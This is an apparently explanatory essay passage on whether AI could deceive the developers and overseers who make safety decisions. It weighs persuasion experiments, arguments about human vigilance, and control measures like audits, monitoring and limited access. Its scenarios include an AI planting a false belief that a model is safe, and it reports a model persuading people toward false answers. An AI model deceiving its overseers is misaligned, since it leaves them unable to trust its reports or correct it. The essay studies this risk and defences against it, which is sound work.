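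How much a developer resembles an experimental subject thus depends on the decision. Developers seldom need an argument to accept a piece of code, because they can run it. To produce a false technical result that held up under testing, a system would need technical ability close to that of the people testing it, and the four skills would contribute little. Conversation matters more for questions of judgement, such as whether a surprising result deserves another month of work. People still make the decisions that are hardest to check, while agents take over more easily checked tasks. OpenAI, for example, says that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

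Even these decisions are better protected against deception than a participant's answer in an experiment. Several people usually make them together over days or weeks, with records of what the AI told each of them. A false belief about whether a model is safe would also have to survive later work by other people, like the lie that has to pass 20 checks. A single successful deception might still sometimes be enough, because one bad decision could do lasting harm before anyone corrected it. But if anyone discovered one lie, the organisation would have reason to re-examine what else the AI had told it.

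### Reasons for doubt

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are hard to fool about things that matter to them. They compare what they hear with what they already believe, and consider whether the speaker is competent and has a reason to mislead them. Propaganda and advertising therefore change fewer minds than many people assume, and work best on people already inclined to agree.

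Barnes gives an evolutionary version of this argument. People have always gained from manipulating others and lost from being manipulated, so evolution should have left few easy ways to manipulate people. Deliberate attempts to find some have also had little success, including MKUltra, the CIA's research programme on mind control, though Barnes suspects that it was not carefully run. Political loyalties are stable too. Only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017, a period that included two presidential elections.

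This is a good reason to doubt that AI will discover a trick that works on everyone, but a weaker reason to doubt that it can deceive people in ordinary ways, which succeed every day. Vigilance depends on having something to compare a claim with. On difficult questions, GPT-5 was much better than human advisers at getting people to agree with false answers. Some of the usual warning signs may also be missing, because language models rarely sound incompetent and a chatbot does not appear to have anything to gain from lying.

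Barnes adds that persuasion has so far been limited by how much time one person can spend with another. Friends and partners probably influence people's views far more than campaigns do, and AI could give anyone that kind of attention. If so, past propaganda may have had weak effects both because people are vigilant and because propagandists could spend little time with each person.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are sceptical for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They object that participants in persuasion experiments usually lose nothing by being persuaded, or are asked for something small that people often do willingly, such as giving a bonus to charity. The later donation experiment with professional canvassers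 and the texting experiment do not refute them, since the first asked for a small gift to charity and the second asked people to install a harmless app.

Their prediction fits open persuasion better than it fits deception. A buyer who pays too much for a car with a failing engine acts against her interests without knowing it, because the seller has convinced her that the deal is good. High stakes still help her, because she has more reason to check what she is told, for example by calling a mechanic, when she could lose thousands of pounds than when she is answering a quiz question. No experiment has shown whether AI keeps its lead over people when the listener has that much to lose.

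The shortage of visible AI persuasion outside the laboratory also supports the sceptics. It is one reason why Linch, who explicitly counts deception as part of persuasion, rates current AI below the typical professional. Tadepalli draws the wider lesson that success at tasks researchers can score may not carry over to messier ones, such as AI research. If tests exaggerate how well AI can deceive people in everyday conditions, they may also exaggerate how much it can help with the open-ended parts of alignment research. Both abilities would then be further away, and it would still be uncertain which would arrive first.

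Narayanan and Kapoor favour the methods that companies already use to control software and staff, such as audits, monitoring, and giving each system only the access it needs, so safety would not depend on whether people can spot a lie. For example, a bank limits how much one clerk can transfer without a second signature, and the limit holds however convincing the clerk is.
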